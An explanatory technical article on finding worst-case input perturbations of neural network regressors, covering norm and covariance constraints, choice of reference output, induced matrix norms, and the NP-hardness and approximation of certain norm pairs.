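# Worst-Case Input Perturbations of Neural Network Regressors: Norm Constraints, Covariance Weighting and the Difficulty of the Search

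## What is the worst input perturbation of a neural network regressor?

A neural network regressor is a trained network that takes in a list of numbers and predicts one or more other numbers, such as a temperature or a price. Its worst input perturbation is the change to the input, among all changes up to a chosen size, that moves the prediction furthest from a reference value, usually the correct answer. Finding that change is an optimisation problem, and the solution gives the largest prediction error that input errors up to that size can cause at one particular input.

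Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, trained a network on about 2.2 million flight records. Each record has fourteen entries. Ten are continuous, including speed, distance, departure delay and an initial estimate of the flight's timing, and four are categorical, such as airline and aircraft type. The network's single output is a refined version of the initial estimate. If someone enters the departure delay and distance slightly wrong, the prediction changes. The worst case is the largest change that errors of that size could cause.

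### Norms, the Jacobian and covariance

A record with n entries is a vector x, an ordered list of n numbers. A perturbation is another vector e of the same length, and the network receives x + e. A norm measures the size of a vector as a single number. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the 2-norm is the straight-line length, and the infinity-norm is the largest absolute value. All three are cases of ‖e‖_p = (|e_1|^p + … + |e_n|^p)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1, with the infinity-norm as the limit as p grows. For e = (0.3, −0.4), the 1-norm is 0.7, the 2-norm is 0.5 and the infinity-norm is 0.4.

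Two perturbations of equal size can change a network's output by very different amounts. For a small perturbation e, the output T(x + e) of a network T is close to T(x) + Je. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with one row per output and one column per input. Suppose a flight predictor with two inputs, distance and delay, has J = (20, 5), in minutes per unit of each input. The perturbations (0.3, −0.4) and (0.3, 0.4) have the same size in every p-norm, but the first changes the prediction by about 6 − 2 = 4 minutes and the second by about 6 + 2 = 8 minutes.

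A covariance matrix describes how a set of inputs varies across the data. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input (the square of the standard deviation), and its other entries hold the covariances, which measure how pairs of inputs vary together. For instance, longer flights tend to have longer initial time estimates, so those two inputs have a positive covariance.

A constrained maximisation problem has an objective, which is the quantity to make as large as possible, and a feasible set, which contains the permitted choices. A maximiser is a permitted choice at which the objective reaches its largest value over the feasible set.

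### The problem in full

Gupta and colleagues define the worst perturbation as any maximiser of the following problem:

maximise over e: ‖T(x + e) − y‖_q

subject to: ‖Σ^(−1/2) e‖_p ≤ δ

T is the trained network, with its weights frozen. Tampering with the training data is a separate subject, and *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) also distinguishes attacks at prediction time from attacks on the training data. The vector x is the record under examination. Each record therefore poses its own problem, and a network can be more sensitive to perturbation on some flights than on others. Only the perturbation e varies during the search. The perturbed prediction is compared with the reference output y. For y, Gupta and colleagues use the true value where they have it and the unperturbed prediction T(x) where they do not.

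The value of q determines how the norm combines the errors in several outputs into one number. The flight predictor has only one output, so every q-norm equals the absolute error and the choice of q makes no difference. For a network with many outputs, q = 1 adds up the absolute errors, and q = ∞ keeps only the largest. Gupta and colleagues justify using these norms by noting that the 1-norm and 2-norm are common training losses and that the infinity-norm is popular in reliability work.

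The other three symbols govern the constraint. δ caps the size of the perturbation, and p determines how the perturbation may be distributed over the inputs. The weighting matrix Σ, typically the covariance of the inputs, determines how changes in different inputs are weighted against each other. It is symmetric and positive definite, so e can move in every direction, but only a limited distance. Σ^(−1/2) is the inverse of its square root. When Σ is diagonal and holds the variances, multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) divides each entry of e by that input's standard deviation. If distances have a standard deviation of 800 km and delays one of 20 minutes, then errors of 80 km and 2 minutes both count as 0.1. *MiniFool* (2025), another method for perturbing network inputs, similarly divides the change in each feature by that feature's uncertainty.

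When Σ is the identity matrix I, the weighting has no effect. For two inputs, the feasible set is then a diamond with corners at distance δ along each axis when p = 1, a disc of radius δ when p = 2, and a square with sides of length 2δ when p = ∞. The diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square. At δ = 0.5, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4) from above lies outside the diamond, on the edge of the disc, and inside the square.

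The same δ therefore allows a much larger set of perturbations under some norms than under others, and the gap widens quickly with the number of inputs. With two inputs and δ = 1, the diamond has area 2, the disc about 3.14 and the square 4. With ten inputs, the number of continuous inputs in the flight data, the volumes are about 0.0003, 2.55 and 1,024. Under p = ∞ every input can change by the full δ at once, whereas under p = 1 the absolute changes must sum to at most δ, which is why the exact solutions of simplified versions of the problem often change a single input by the full δ and leave the rest alone.

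### From classifiers to regressors

Deep-learning researchers first studied this problem in classifiers, networks that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image, in the 2-norm, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found changes that people could hardly see, and named the resulting images "adversarial examples". The direction of a change matters so much that these small changes did more damage than much larger random noise. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were designed for.

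A perturbation makes a classifier fail if it changes the label. Suppose a classifier labels flights "on time" or "late". A perturbation that cuts its score for "on time" from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the label unchanged, while a much smaller drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it to "late". The attacker therefore has to cross a decision boundary, and a large movement in the wrong direction doesn't help.

Unlike a classifier, a regressor has no decision boundary. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, concluded that for regression it is enough to make the output deviation as large as possible. This objective is simpler than the one in classification, but the result is harder to interpret because, as Nguyen and Raff (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, any change in a regressor's input should be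 expected to change its output somewhat. For example, a flight predictor that ignored departure delays would be stable but of little use. A worst-case deviation above zero is therefore not a defect in itself, and how much deviation is too much depends on the application.

Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that attacks on regressors have no formal definition, and measures performance on perturbed test data instead. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) sets a threshold θ and counts a perturbation as successful if it shifts the output by at least that amount. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) studies networks that rate the emotions in music. Its attack has no threshold and pushes the predicted ratings as far as possible from the annotated ones.

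In *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018), Balda, Behboodi and Mathar maximised the 2-norm of the change in the prediction, subject to a limit on the p-norm of the perturbation. Their later, longer paper put the true output y into the objective and applied the method to image colourisation and to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Both papers treat all inputs as if they had a common scale, which works for pixels but works poorly for a table of speeds, altitudes and delays. The 2021 formulation added the weighting matrix Σ and allowed any output norm q.

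### Three formulations

Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, distinguished three ways of posing an attack on a classifier. Carried over to regressors, they are:

- the budget form: maximise the damage, subject to size ≤ δ;
- the smallest-perturbation form: minimise the size, subject to damage ≥ t;
- the penalised form: maximise damage − λ × size, for some constant λ > 0.

Gupta and colleagues state their problem in the budget form. Statisticians use an averaged version of it. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) measures robustness by the expected value, over random inputs, of the largest squared error within a p-norm ball of radius r around the input. When r = 0, this is the ordinary expected squared error.

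*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), a study of regressors that read brain signals, uses the smallest-perturbation form, where the aim is to find the smallest change, in the 2-norm, that raises the output to at least t above the true value. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, applied a similar method to a network that approximates the equations of an electricity grid. Parker searched for the smallest change to a training example, in the 1-norm, at which the network predicts an acceptable voltage while the equations put that voltage at least 0.04 below the permitted minimum of 0.94 (both as fractions of the nominal voltage). In one case, changing a single input voltage by 0.04 was enough.

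An engineer who knows a sensor's tolerance needs the budget form, while one who knows that an error of ten minutes is intolerable needs the smallest perturbation that produces it. Both forms can be expressed through one function, D(δ), the greatest damage possible within budget δ. D(δ) never decreases as δ grows, and the size of the smallest perturbation that causes damage t is the smallest δ at which D(δ) reaches t. No such δ exists if the output cannot move that far. The budget form always gives a damage figure for a regressor, but for a classifier it can give a perturbation that doesn't change the label.

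Szegedy and colleagues introduced the penalised form because they could not solve their smallest-perturbation problem exactly. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss, and searched for a suitable weight. They noted that this would be exact for convex losses but is only an approximation for neural networks. For regressors, choosing the right constants does not always give all three forms the same optimum, although Chan states in a lecture that it does. A network with one input is enough to provide a counterexample.

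The function T(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 3 above 1. At x = 0.8 it predicts 0.8, which we assume is correct. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, the largest downward change gives T(0.3) = 0.3, an error of 0.5, and the largest upward change gives T(1.3) = 1.9, an error of 1.1. The worst perturbation is therefore +0.5. In the smallest-perturbation form of the problem, the smallest change that causes an error of 1.1 is also +0.5.

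If we instead subtract a penalty λ|e|, the objective grows without limit when λ is below 3, because above x = 1 each further unit of perturbation adds 3 to the error and only λ to the penalty. When λ is 3 or more, the penalty for any perturbation exceeds the error it adds, so the best choice is e = 0. No value of λ therefore gives +0.5. In *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (2020), Chan derives the same kind of breakdown for a linear classifier with a 1-norm penalty. A squared penalty λe² recovers +0.5 at λ = 3. But as λ rises past 5, the best perturbation jumps from size 0.3 to size 0.1, so no λ matches a budget of 0.25, whose worst perturbation is +0.25 with an error of 0.35.

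### What the analyst knows, and what the answer is for

Gupta and colleagues assume a white-box setting, in which the analyst knows the network's architecture and all its weights. With that knowledge the Jacobian is available exactly. For a network with L layers, Balda and colleagues write it as the product

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1

where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l and D_l is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the current input. Someone who can only query the network has a harder search. The maximum itself stays the same, though, since it depends on T, x, y and the constraint and on nobody's knowledge of them. An outsider may find a less damaging perturbation than the white-box analyst could, but never one that exceeds the true maximum.

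In security testing, an adversary chooses e deliberately, but the mathematics does not require an adversary. The perturbation can also represent a sensor's miscalibration or a typing error, and the worst case then shows how much an error of that size could change the prediction. Signal-processing engineers have long studied how a known disturbance at a system's input affects its output, which they call perturbation analysis or sensitivity analysis, and Balda and colleagues present their method as an extension of that work. Gupta and colleagues also restrict the perturbation to a chosen group of inputs, which helps identify the inputs to which the prediction is most sensitive. In the flight data, they leave the four categorical entries unchanged because replacing one airline with another is not a small change.

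## Which output should the damaged prediction be compared with?

Suppose a network predicts that a flight will take 120 minutes and the flight takes 117. Perturbing the recorded distance and delay raises the prediction to 130 minutes, and a flight that really had the perturbed values would have taken 127. The perturbed prediction is then 10 minutes above the unperturbed prediction T(x), 13 minutes above the true value y, and 3 minutes above the correct answer for the perturbed input. Any of these three values can serve as the reference output, and the worst perturbation can depend on the choice.

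Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of a successful attack on a classifier in the same way. Some researchers require the prediction on the perturbed input to differ from the original prediction, some from the true label of the original input, and some from the true label of the perturbed input. The definitions extend to other loss functions, so for a regressor "differs from" can be replaced with a distance between the two values.

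The right reference depends on what the perturbation represents. If a clerk mistypes the delay, the flight itself is unchanged and y is still the correct output, but if the perturbed record describes a different flight, the correct output changes too. Comparing with T(x) measures only how far the prediction moves, which is called the fooling error, and doesn't require knowing the true output. Gupta and colleagues report the fooling error alongside ordinary error metrics.

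### The true value and the unperturbed prediction

Write r = T(x) − y for the residual, the error that the network makes before anyone perturbs the input. Since T(x + e) − y is the sum of T(x + e) − T(x) and r, the triangle inequality gives, for every e,

| ‖T(x + e) − y‖_q − ‖T(x + e) − T(x)‖_q | ≤ ‖r‖_q

The maxima of the two objectives therefore also differ by at most ‖r‖_q. In the flight example they are 13 and 10 minutes (calculated below), and the gap equals the residual of 3 minutes. The perturbation that maximises the fooling error may not maximise the error relative to y, but the error it causes relative to y is within 2‖r‖_q of the maximum. The choice between y and T(x) hardly matters for an accurate network and a generous budget, but it does matter when the residual is comparable to the change in output that the budget allows.

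Replacing T(x + e) with T(x) + Je gives the linearised problem of maximising ‖r + Je‖_q under the same constraint as before, where r is the residual. Using T(x) as the reference is equivalent to setting r = 0.

With one output, J is a single row. Call it the gradient g, so that the objective is |r + gᵀe|, where gᵀe is the sum of the products of matching entries. Setting u = Σ^(−1/2) e turns gᵀe into (Σ^(1/2) g)ᵀu and the constraint into ‖u‖_p ≤ δ. Hölder's inequality then limits |gᵀe| to δ‖Σ^(1/2) g‖_p*, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1, and some allowed e reaches the limit. The p*-norm is the dual of the p-norm: the 1-norm and the infinity-norm are each other's duals, and the 2-norm is its own. The largest error is therefore

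|r| + δ‖Σ^(1/2) g‖_p*

and it occurs when gᵀe has the same sign as r. If the network already predicts too long a flight, the worst perturbation makes the prediction longer still.

For the flight, take g = (20, 5), Σ = I, p = ∞ and δ = 0.4. The dual norm of g is 20 + 5 = 25, so the prediction can move by up to 10 minutes. The perturbation (0.4, 0.4) gives a prediction of 130 and an error of 13. Its opposite, (−0.4, −0.4), gives a prediction of 110 and an error of 7. Both have a fooling error of 10, so an analyst who compares with T(x) has no reason to prefer either.

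The formula is exact for linear regression. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, proved it for the unweighted p-norms. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, gave the maximising perturbation for any norm, and either sign is optimal when the residual is zero. The second term can be large even when the residual is small. Ribeiro and Schön describe a model with m weakly informative inputs, in which the mean squared error is 1/m but the 1-norm of the coefficients is √m. With 100 inputs, the typical error is 0.1, but moving every input by 0.1 (about 0.7 standard deviations) can add 1 to the error.

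### Several outputs

With several outputs, the residual can change the direction of the worst perturbation as well as its sign. One example has two inputs and two outputs, with J = diag(2, 1), r = (0, 3), Σ = I, δ = 1 and p = q = 2. The network is accurate on the first output, which is the more sensitive one, and is off by 3 on the second.

An analyst who ignores r picks e = (±1, 0), because the first input has the larger effect. The error vector is then (±2, 3), with length √13 ≈ 3.606. The perturbation (0, 1) moves the prediction only half as far, but it adds to an existing error and gives (0, 4), which has the maximum length of 4.

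As the budget grows, the residual loses its influence. At δ = 10 the best perturbation is about (±9.95, 1), with an error of 20.30, and ignoring the residual gives (±10, 0) and 20.22. At small budgets the residual dominates. The squared error is

‖r + Je‖₂² = ‖r‖₂² + 2(Jᵀr)ᵀe + ‖Je‖₂²

and for small e the middle term outweighs the last one, so the worst perturbation points along Jᵀr unless that vector is zero.

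Balda and colleagues call the linearised problem with a residual NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Since y is usually unknown, they then assume y ≈ T(x), which reduces the problem to computing an induced norm, the largest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation. But for some values of p and q, the problem is easy even with the residual. When q = ∞, the one-output formula can be applied to each output separately, and the largest result is the maximum. When p = 1 and Σ = I, a maximum lies at a corner of the diamond, so it is enough to try +δ and −δ on one input at a time.

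The case p = q = 2 is also tractable because it is a trust-region subproblem. The task is to maximise a quadratic function over a ball, or over an ellipsoid when Σ is not the identity. The name comes from algorithms that repeatedly solve this problem within a region where a quadratic approximation is trusted. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) treats exactly this form, with a linear term and an ellipsoidal constraint.

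The example shows why a global maximum can be recognised. For every allowed e, the quantity 4(1 − e₁² − e₂²) is zero or positive, so adding it to the squared error can only raise the value:

4e₁² + (e₂ + 3)² + 4(1 − e₁² − e₂²) = 16 − 3(e₂ − 1)²

The right-hand side never exceeds 16, so no allowed perturbation gives an error above 4, and the perturbation (0, 1) gives exactly 4. In general, one adds λ(δ² − ‖e‖₂²), with λ large enough to cancel the upward curvature of the quadratic. For a ball, some λ always makes the upper bound equal to the true maximum, so the problem reduces to finding that λ.

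Hazan and Koren's algorithm uses binary search to find the maximum value, testing each guess with eigenvalue computations. Up to logarithmic factors, its worst-case running time matches that of a single largest-eigenvalue computation, so the residual adds little running time. Without the ball constraint, the problem is much harder. *Local Optimality Conditions for a Class of Hidden Convex Optimization* (2021) notes that even checking whether a point is a local optimum of a general nonconvex quadratic program is NP-hard.

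Older trust-region methods have numerical trouble in the "hard case", where the linear term is nearly orthogonal to the eigenvectors of the extreme eigenvalue (the largest, in a maximisation). Changing the residual in the example to r = (0, 2) produces this case. The upper bound becomes 28/3 − 3(e₂ − 2/3)², which is largest at e₂ = 2/3 and doesn't depend on e₁. The requirement that e have length 1 then gives e₁ ≈ ±0.745, and the error is about 3.055.

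### Starting a gradient search

Most searches on real networks are gradient methods, which move e step by step in the direction that increases the objective fastest. With T(x) as the reference, such a search cannot start from e = 0. The gradient of the squared objective is

2J(x + e)ᵀ(T(x + e) − T(x))

where J(x + e) is the Jacobian at the perturbed input. At e = 0 the second factor is zero, so the gradient is zero whatever the network. The search is sitting at the minimum of the function it is meant to maximise.

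Balda and colleagues therefore begin at a random point inside the allowed set. This starting perturbation can be very small. With J = diag(2, 1) and steps of 0.1 times JᵀJe, each step multiplies e₁ by 1.4 and e₂ by 1.1. Ten steps from (0.01, 0.01) give about (0.289, 0.026), so the perturbation is now mostly in the more sensitive input.

With y as the reference, the gradient at e = 0 is 2Jᵀr, which is usually not zero, but a random start can still help. For example, when r = (0, 2), a search from zero moves only along the second axis because the gradient never has a component along the first. It stops at (0, 1) with an error of 3 and misses the maximum of 3.055.

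### When the right answer changes too

Changing the input may change the right answer, so a large change in the prediction can be correct. Diochnos and colleagues raise this point for classifiers. Comparing with the original prediction is equivalent to comparing with the perturbed input's label only if the original prediction was right and nearby inputs share the same label. They argue for using the perturbed input's label by default because they found that the choice of comparison can significantly change the results, even for simple rules that require certain bits of the input to equal 1.

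For regressors, the assumption about nearby inputs almost never holds exactly. A slightly longer flight, for example, takes slightly more time. By the triangle inequality again, using y in place of the correct answer for the perturbed input misstates the error by at most the distance between y and that answer, which is often unknown. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) rejects the perturbed input's label as a reference because perturbed points usually have no labels.

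Some regressors imitate a calculation that can be rerun. Sun (2025, revised 2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, studied networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. A neural operator maps one function to another, for example the initial velocity of a fluid along a line to its velocity at a later time. On a computer both functions are long vectors of values on a grid, so the network is a regressor with many inputs and outputs. A numerical solver G computes the reference at any input, including a perturbed one, and Sun maximises

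‖T(x + e) − G(x + e)‖_q

If the network reproduced the solver perfectly, this error would be zero for every e, but the damaged prediction could still be far from both T(x) and G(x) because the solution had changed. The solver is itself an approximation, so its error limits the accuracy of the comparison.

In the linearised problem, r is still T(x) − G(x), but J is replaced by H = J_T − J_G, the difference between the network's Jacobian and the solver's. The flight example shows the effect if the correct duration has gradient (18, 7) and the network's prediction has gradient (20, 5). The perturbation (0.4, 0.4) raises both the prediction and the correct answer by 10 minutes, so the error stays at 3 minutes. The difference of the gradients is (2, −2), so the worst perturbation is (0.4, −0.4). It raises the prediction by only 6 minutes, to 126, but it raises the correct answer by only 4.4, to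 121.4, so the error grows to 4.6.

A gradient search on Sun's objective needs the solver's derivatives as well as its outputs. If the search recomputes G(x + e) at each step but treats it as a constant when differentiating, it follows J_Tᵀ times the current error instead of the correct direction, (J_T − J_G)ᵀ times that error.

Sun also asked whether the input directions that move the prediction most are the ones that move it away from the solver's output. To find out, Sun computed the right singular vectors of the Jacobians of the network, the solver and the difference H. These vectors are perpendicular input directions, ranked by how strongly the Jacobian amplifies them in the 2-norm. The tests used Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, and two network designs, the Fourier neural operator (FNO) and DeepONet. The table gives the average similarity of the top-ranked directions,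 where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

| Network and viscosity | Network and solver | Network and difference | Solver and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNO, 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.427 | 0.438 |
| FNO, 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.218 | 0.206 |
| DeepONet, 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.985 | 0.010 |

Nearly the same input perturbation moves the FNO's prediction and the solver's answer most, and much of the movement cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. The directions that separate the two outputs are different and have a much weaker effect. At viscosity 0.01, the largest amplification is 1.38 for the network and 0.037 for the difference between network and solver. The separating direction also oscillates far more rapidly along the line, with half of its energy above roughly the 80th Fourier mode, whereas the top directions for the network and the solver are concentrated in the first few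 modes. At viscosity 0.001, the top directions hardly differ in how rapidly they oscillate, and the similarity between those for the network and those for the difference rises to 0.78 when the top two of each are compared.

DeepONet showed the opposite pattern. Its strongest direction nearly matched that of the difference between the network and the solver, and was almost perpendicular to the solver's. A perturbation chosen only to move the prediction would therefore also tend to move it away from the right answer. How much it matters to leave out the solver thus depends on the network.

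For small budgets, the squared error grows fastest along Hᵀr, which depends on the residual r and need not be the top singular vector of H. Across 150 cases on Burgers' equation, from six differently trained networks, the perturbations that Sun's search found had an average similarity of 0.76 to Hᵀr and 0.25 to the top singular vector.

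## How do the input and output norms change a linearised problem?

With the residual set to zero and Σ = I, the linearised problem is to maximise ‖Je‖_q over all perturbations with ‖e‖_p ≤ δ. (Any other weighting matrix replaces J with JΣ^(1/2) and changes nothing else in this section.) Doubling e doubles Je, so the best perturbation uses the whole budget, and the maximum is proportional to δ:

max ‖Je‖_q = δ · ‖J‖_p→q, where ‖J‖_p→q is the largest value of ‖Ju‖_q over vectors u with ‖u‖_p = 1

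Gupta and colleagues base their method on ‖J‖_p→q, the induced norm of J. The budget δ affects only the amount of damage, and the direction of the worst perturbation depends on J, p and q. With a residual, the direction could also change as δ grew.

Suppose a network predicts the temperature and humidity of a greenhouse from the settings of a heater and a steam humidifier, and its Jacobian is

J = [[5, 1], [−2, 3]]

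The rows correspond to the outputs and the columns to the inputs. One unit of extra heating raises the predicted temperature by 5 and lowers the predicted humidity by 2, while one unit of extra steam raises the temperature prediction by 1 and the humidity prediction by 3. The norms add and compare these numbers directly, so this example assumes that one unit matters equally on every scale. The table gives the induced norm for nine pairs of p and q, with a perturbation that attains it at δ = 1. The negative of each perturbation also attains the norm.

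| | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 7 at (1, 0) | 5.385 at (1, 0) | 5 at (1, 0) |
| p = 2 | 7.280 at (0.962, −0.275) | 5.390 at (0.999, −0.052) | 5.099 at (0.981, 0.196) |
| p = ∞ | 9 at (1, −1) | 6.403 at (1, −1) | 6 at (1, 1) |

With p = 1, the worst-case perturbation changes only one input, here the heater. With p = ∞, it moves both inputs to their limits, leaving only the signs to choose. With p = 2, it mostly changes the heater and changes the humidifier a little.

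The output norm can change the sign of an entry in the worst-case perturbation. Under p = ∞, the perturbation (1, 1) changes the outputs by (6, 1), and (1, −1) changes them by (4, −5). The first change is larger when q = ∞ (6 versus 5), but the second is larger when q = 1 (9 versus 7). An analyst who cares about the total error but computes the perturbation with q = ∞, because that is easier, would find a total error of 7 rather than the maximum of 9.

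The values grow down each column of the table because the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc lies inside the square. They shrink along each row because a vector's 1-norm is never smaller than its 2-norm, and its 2-norm is never smaller than its infinity-norm. A larger value in one cell than in another therefore doesn't mean the network is less stable.

### Three families with exact solutions

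When p = 1, every point of the diamond is a weighted average of its corners, and the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. The maximum of ‖Je‖_q therefore occurs at a corner, where only one input has changed, by δ. Changing input i by δ moves the outputs by δ times column i of J, so ‖J‖_1→q is the largest q-norm among the columns. The columns of the greenhouse Jacobian are (5, −2) and (1, 3). Their 1-norms are 7 and 4, their 2-norms are 5.385 and 3.162, and their infinity-norms are 5 and 3, so the heater is the worst input in all three cases.

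**q = ∞.** By the dual-norm formula for one output, each output can move by at most δ‖a‖_p*, where a is its row of J. So ‖J‖_p→∞ is the largest p*-norm among the rows. For p > 1, the perturbation that attains it is

e_i = δ · sign(a_i) · |a_i|^(p*−1) / ‖a‖_p*^(p*−1)

with a the row that has the largest p*-norm. At p = 2 this perturbation is parallel to the row, and at p = ∞ it keeps only the signs of the row's entries. In the example, the temperature row (5, 1) has the larger norm for every p, so the maximiser is (5, 1)/√26 ≈ (0.981, 0.196) for p = 2 and (1, 1) for p = ∞.

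When **p = q = 2**, the squared objective is eᵀ(JᵀJ)e. JᵀJ is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues λ_i are never negative. If e has coefficients c_i along these eigenvectors, the squared objective is the sum of λ_i c_i², and the squared coefficients add up to at most δ². The sum is largest when e has length δ and lies along an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The induced norm is therefore the square root of that eigenvalue, which is the largest singular value of J. In the example, JᵀJ = [[29, −1], [−1, 10]], with eigenvalues of about 29.05 and 9.95, so the induced norm is √29.05 ≈ 5.390.

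The six pairs for which Gupta and colleagues list maximisers all belong to these families. The pairs (1,1), (1,2) and (1,∞) have p = 1, (2,∞) and (∞,∞) have q = ∞, and the sixth is (2,2). The first two families also include unlisted pairs, such as (1,3) and (3,∞), which are no harder to solve. According to *Estimating the Matrix p→q Norm* (Guth, Maldague and Urschel, 2023), these three families are the only cases in which anyone can efficiently compute the norm of an arbitrary matrix to any desired accuracy.

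### Networks with one output

When a network has one output, q makes no difference and J is a single row g, so the row formula gives an exact answer for every p. For the flight predictor with g = (20, 5) and δ = 1, the results are:

| p | Largest change in minutes | Perturbation (distance, delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 20.6 | (0.970, 0.243) |
| 3 | 21.6 | (0.962, 0.481) |
| ∞ | 25 | (1, 1) |

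As p grows, the less sensitive input moves further, because moving it takes less of the budget away from the more sensitive one. Gupta and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, all with a single output, so their results provide no evidence about the choice of q.

Some networks with several outputs behave almost as simply. *On the Induced Norms of Matrices and Grothendieck problems* (Truong and Duong, 2026) gives the norm of a rank-one matrix J = uvᵀ as ‖u‖_q · ‖v‖_p*. When a network's linearisation has this form, its outputs always move in the proportions given by u, so q changes the reported damage but not which perturbation is worst.

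### Why three pairs are hard

The pairs (∞,2), (∞,1) and (2,1) lie outside the three families. The argument about corners still works for the first two, since a box is also the set of weighted averages of its corners. But a box in n dimensions has 2^n corners, while a diamond has only 2n. Opposite corners give equal values, which leaves 2^(n−1) corners of the box to check. The ten continuous inputs of the flight data would require checking 512 corners, which a computer can do almost instantly, but 100 inputs would require checking about 6 × 10^29.

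A fast method would have to find the best corner without checking them all. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009) showed in *Matrix p-Norms Are NP-Hard to Approximate If p ≠ 1, 2, ∞* that such a method would also solve MaxCut, which is NP-hard. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and the MaxCut problem is to divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

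To turn a graph into a matrix M, give each point a column and each edge a row. The row for an edge has +1 in the column of one endpoint, −1 in the column of the other, and zeros elsewhere. If M is a Jacobian, each point is an input and each edge is an output equal to the difference between two inputs. At a corner of the box with δ = 1, every input is +1 or −1, and the signs divide the points into two groups. An edge within a group gives an output of 0, and an edge between the groups gives +2 or −2. The squared 2-norm of the output is therefore four times the number of separated edges, and

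‖M‖_∞→2 = 2 · √(size of the largest cut)

For example, a triangle has the matrix

M = [[1, −1, 0], [0, 1, −1], [1, 0, −1]]

The perturbation (1, 1, 1) puts all three points in the same group and changes no output. The perturbation (1, −1, −1) separates the first point from the other two and changes the outputs by (2, 0, 2), which has length √8 ≈ 2.828. No division of three points into two groups can separate the endpoints of all three edges, so this length is the maximum.

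For a general q, the norm of M is 2c^(1/q), where c is the size of the largest cut, so the same construction covers (∞,1). Each hard matrix M is the Jacobian of a possible regressor, the one-layer linear network T(x) = Mx. The problem is therefore already hard for linear regression with many outputs.

Close approximation is also hard. Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the largest cut to better than a factor of 16/17. Hendrickx and Olshevsky used this result to rule out, under the same condition, polynomial-time algorithms that guarantee a relative error below about 3% for (∞,1) or about 0.76% for (∞,2).

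### Moving the signs to the outputs

For the pair (2,1), the feasible set is a ball and has no corners. The signs come from the output norm instead. The 1-norm of a vector v is the largest value of sᵀv over all vectors s with entries ±1, because the best s matches the sign of every entry. Hence

max over e of ‖Je‖_1 = max over s and e of sᵀJe = max over s and e of (Jᵀs)ᵀe

For a fixed s, the best e of length δ points along Jᵀs and gives δ‖Jᵀs‖_2. We then choose the signs in s to make Jᵀs as long as possible, which is the (∞,2) problem for the transposed matrix. In the greenhouse example, s = (1, 1) adds the two rows and gives (3, 4), with length 5. The choice s = (1, −1) subtracts the second row from the first and gives (7, −2), with length √53 ≈ 7.280. Dividing (7, −2) by its length gives the perturbation in the table.

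This is a case of a general duality,

‖J‖_p→q = ‖Jᵀ‖_q*→p*

where p* and q* are the dual exponents. It shows that the families p = 1 and q = ∞ are the same problem seen from opposite sides. It also links (1,1) to (∞,∞) and (1,2) to (2,∞). Lewis (2010), in *A top nine list*, proved a formula for each of the nine pairs, including the three that require a search over signs.

Duality can make a hard pair easy in practice. The pair (∞,1) is its own dual, so the analyst can search over the signs of the inputs or the signs of the outputs, whichever are fewer. Suppose a network predicts three numbers from an image of 784 pixels. The image has 2^784 sign patterns, but the outputs have only eight, or four once opposite patterns are paired. For each output pattern s, the best perturbation moves every pixel by δ in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry of Jᵀs. The pair (2,1) is equally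 manageable for this network. Duality doesn't help with (∞,2), because the dual problem still involves choosing a sign for every pixel.

Hardness also refers to the worst matrices, so the norm of a particular matrix may still be easy to compute. Truong and Duong give an exact formula for diagonal matrices, in which each output depends only on its own input. When p ≤ q, the norm is the largest absolute entry on the diagonal. When p > q, it is the s-norm of the diagonal, where s = pq/(p − q). For diag(2, 1), the norms for (2,1) and (∞,2) are both √5 ≈ 2.236, and the norm for (∞,1) is 3.

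### Approximating the hard pairs

The (∞,2) problem has a polynomial-time approximation with a proven guarantee. At a corner with signs s_i, the squared objective is the sum of (JᵀJ)_ij s_i s_j over all i and j. The approximation replaces each sign s_i with a unit vector v_i in a high-dimensional space, and each product s_i s_j with the inner product of v_i and v_j. The signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the new maximum is at least as large as the old one. The new problem is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem solvable to any accuracy in polynomial time.

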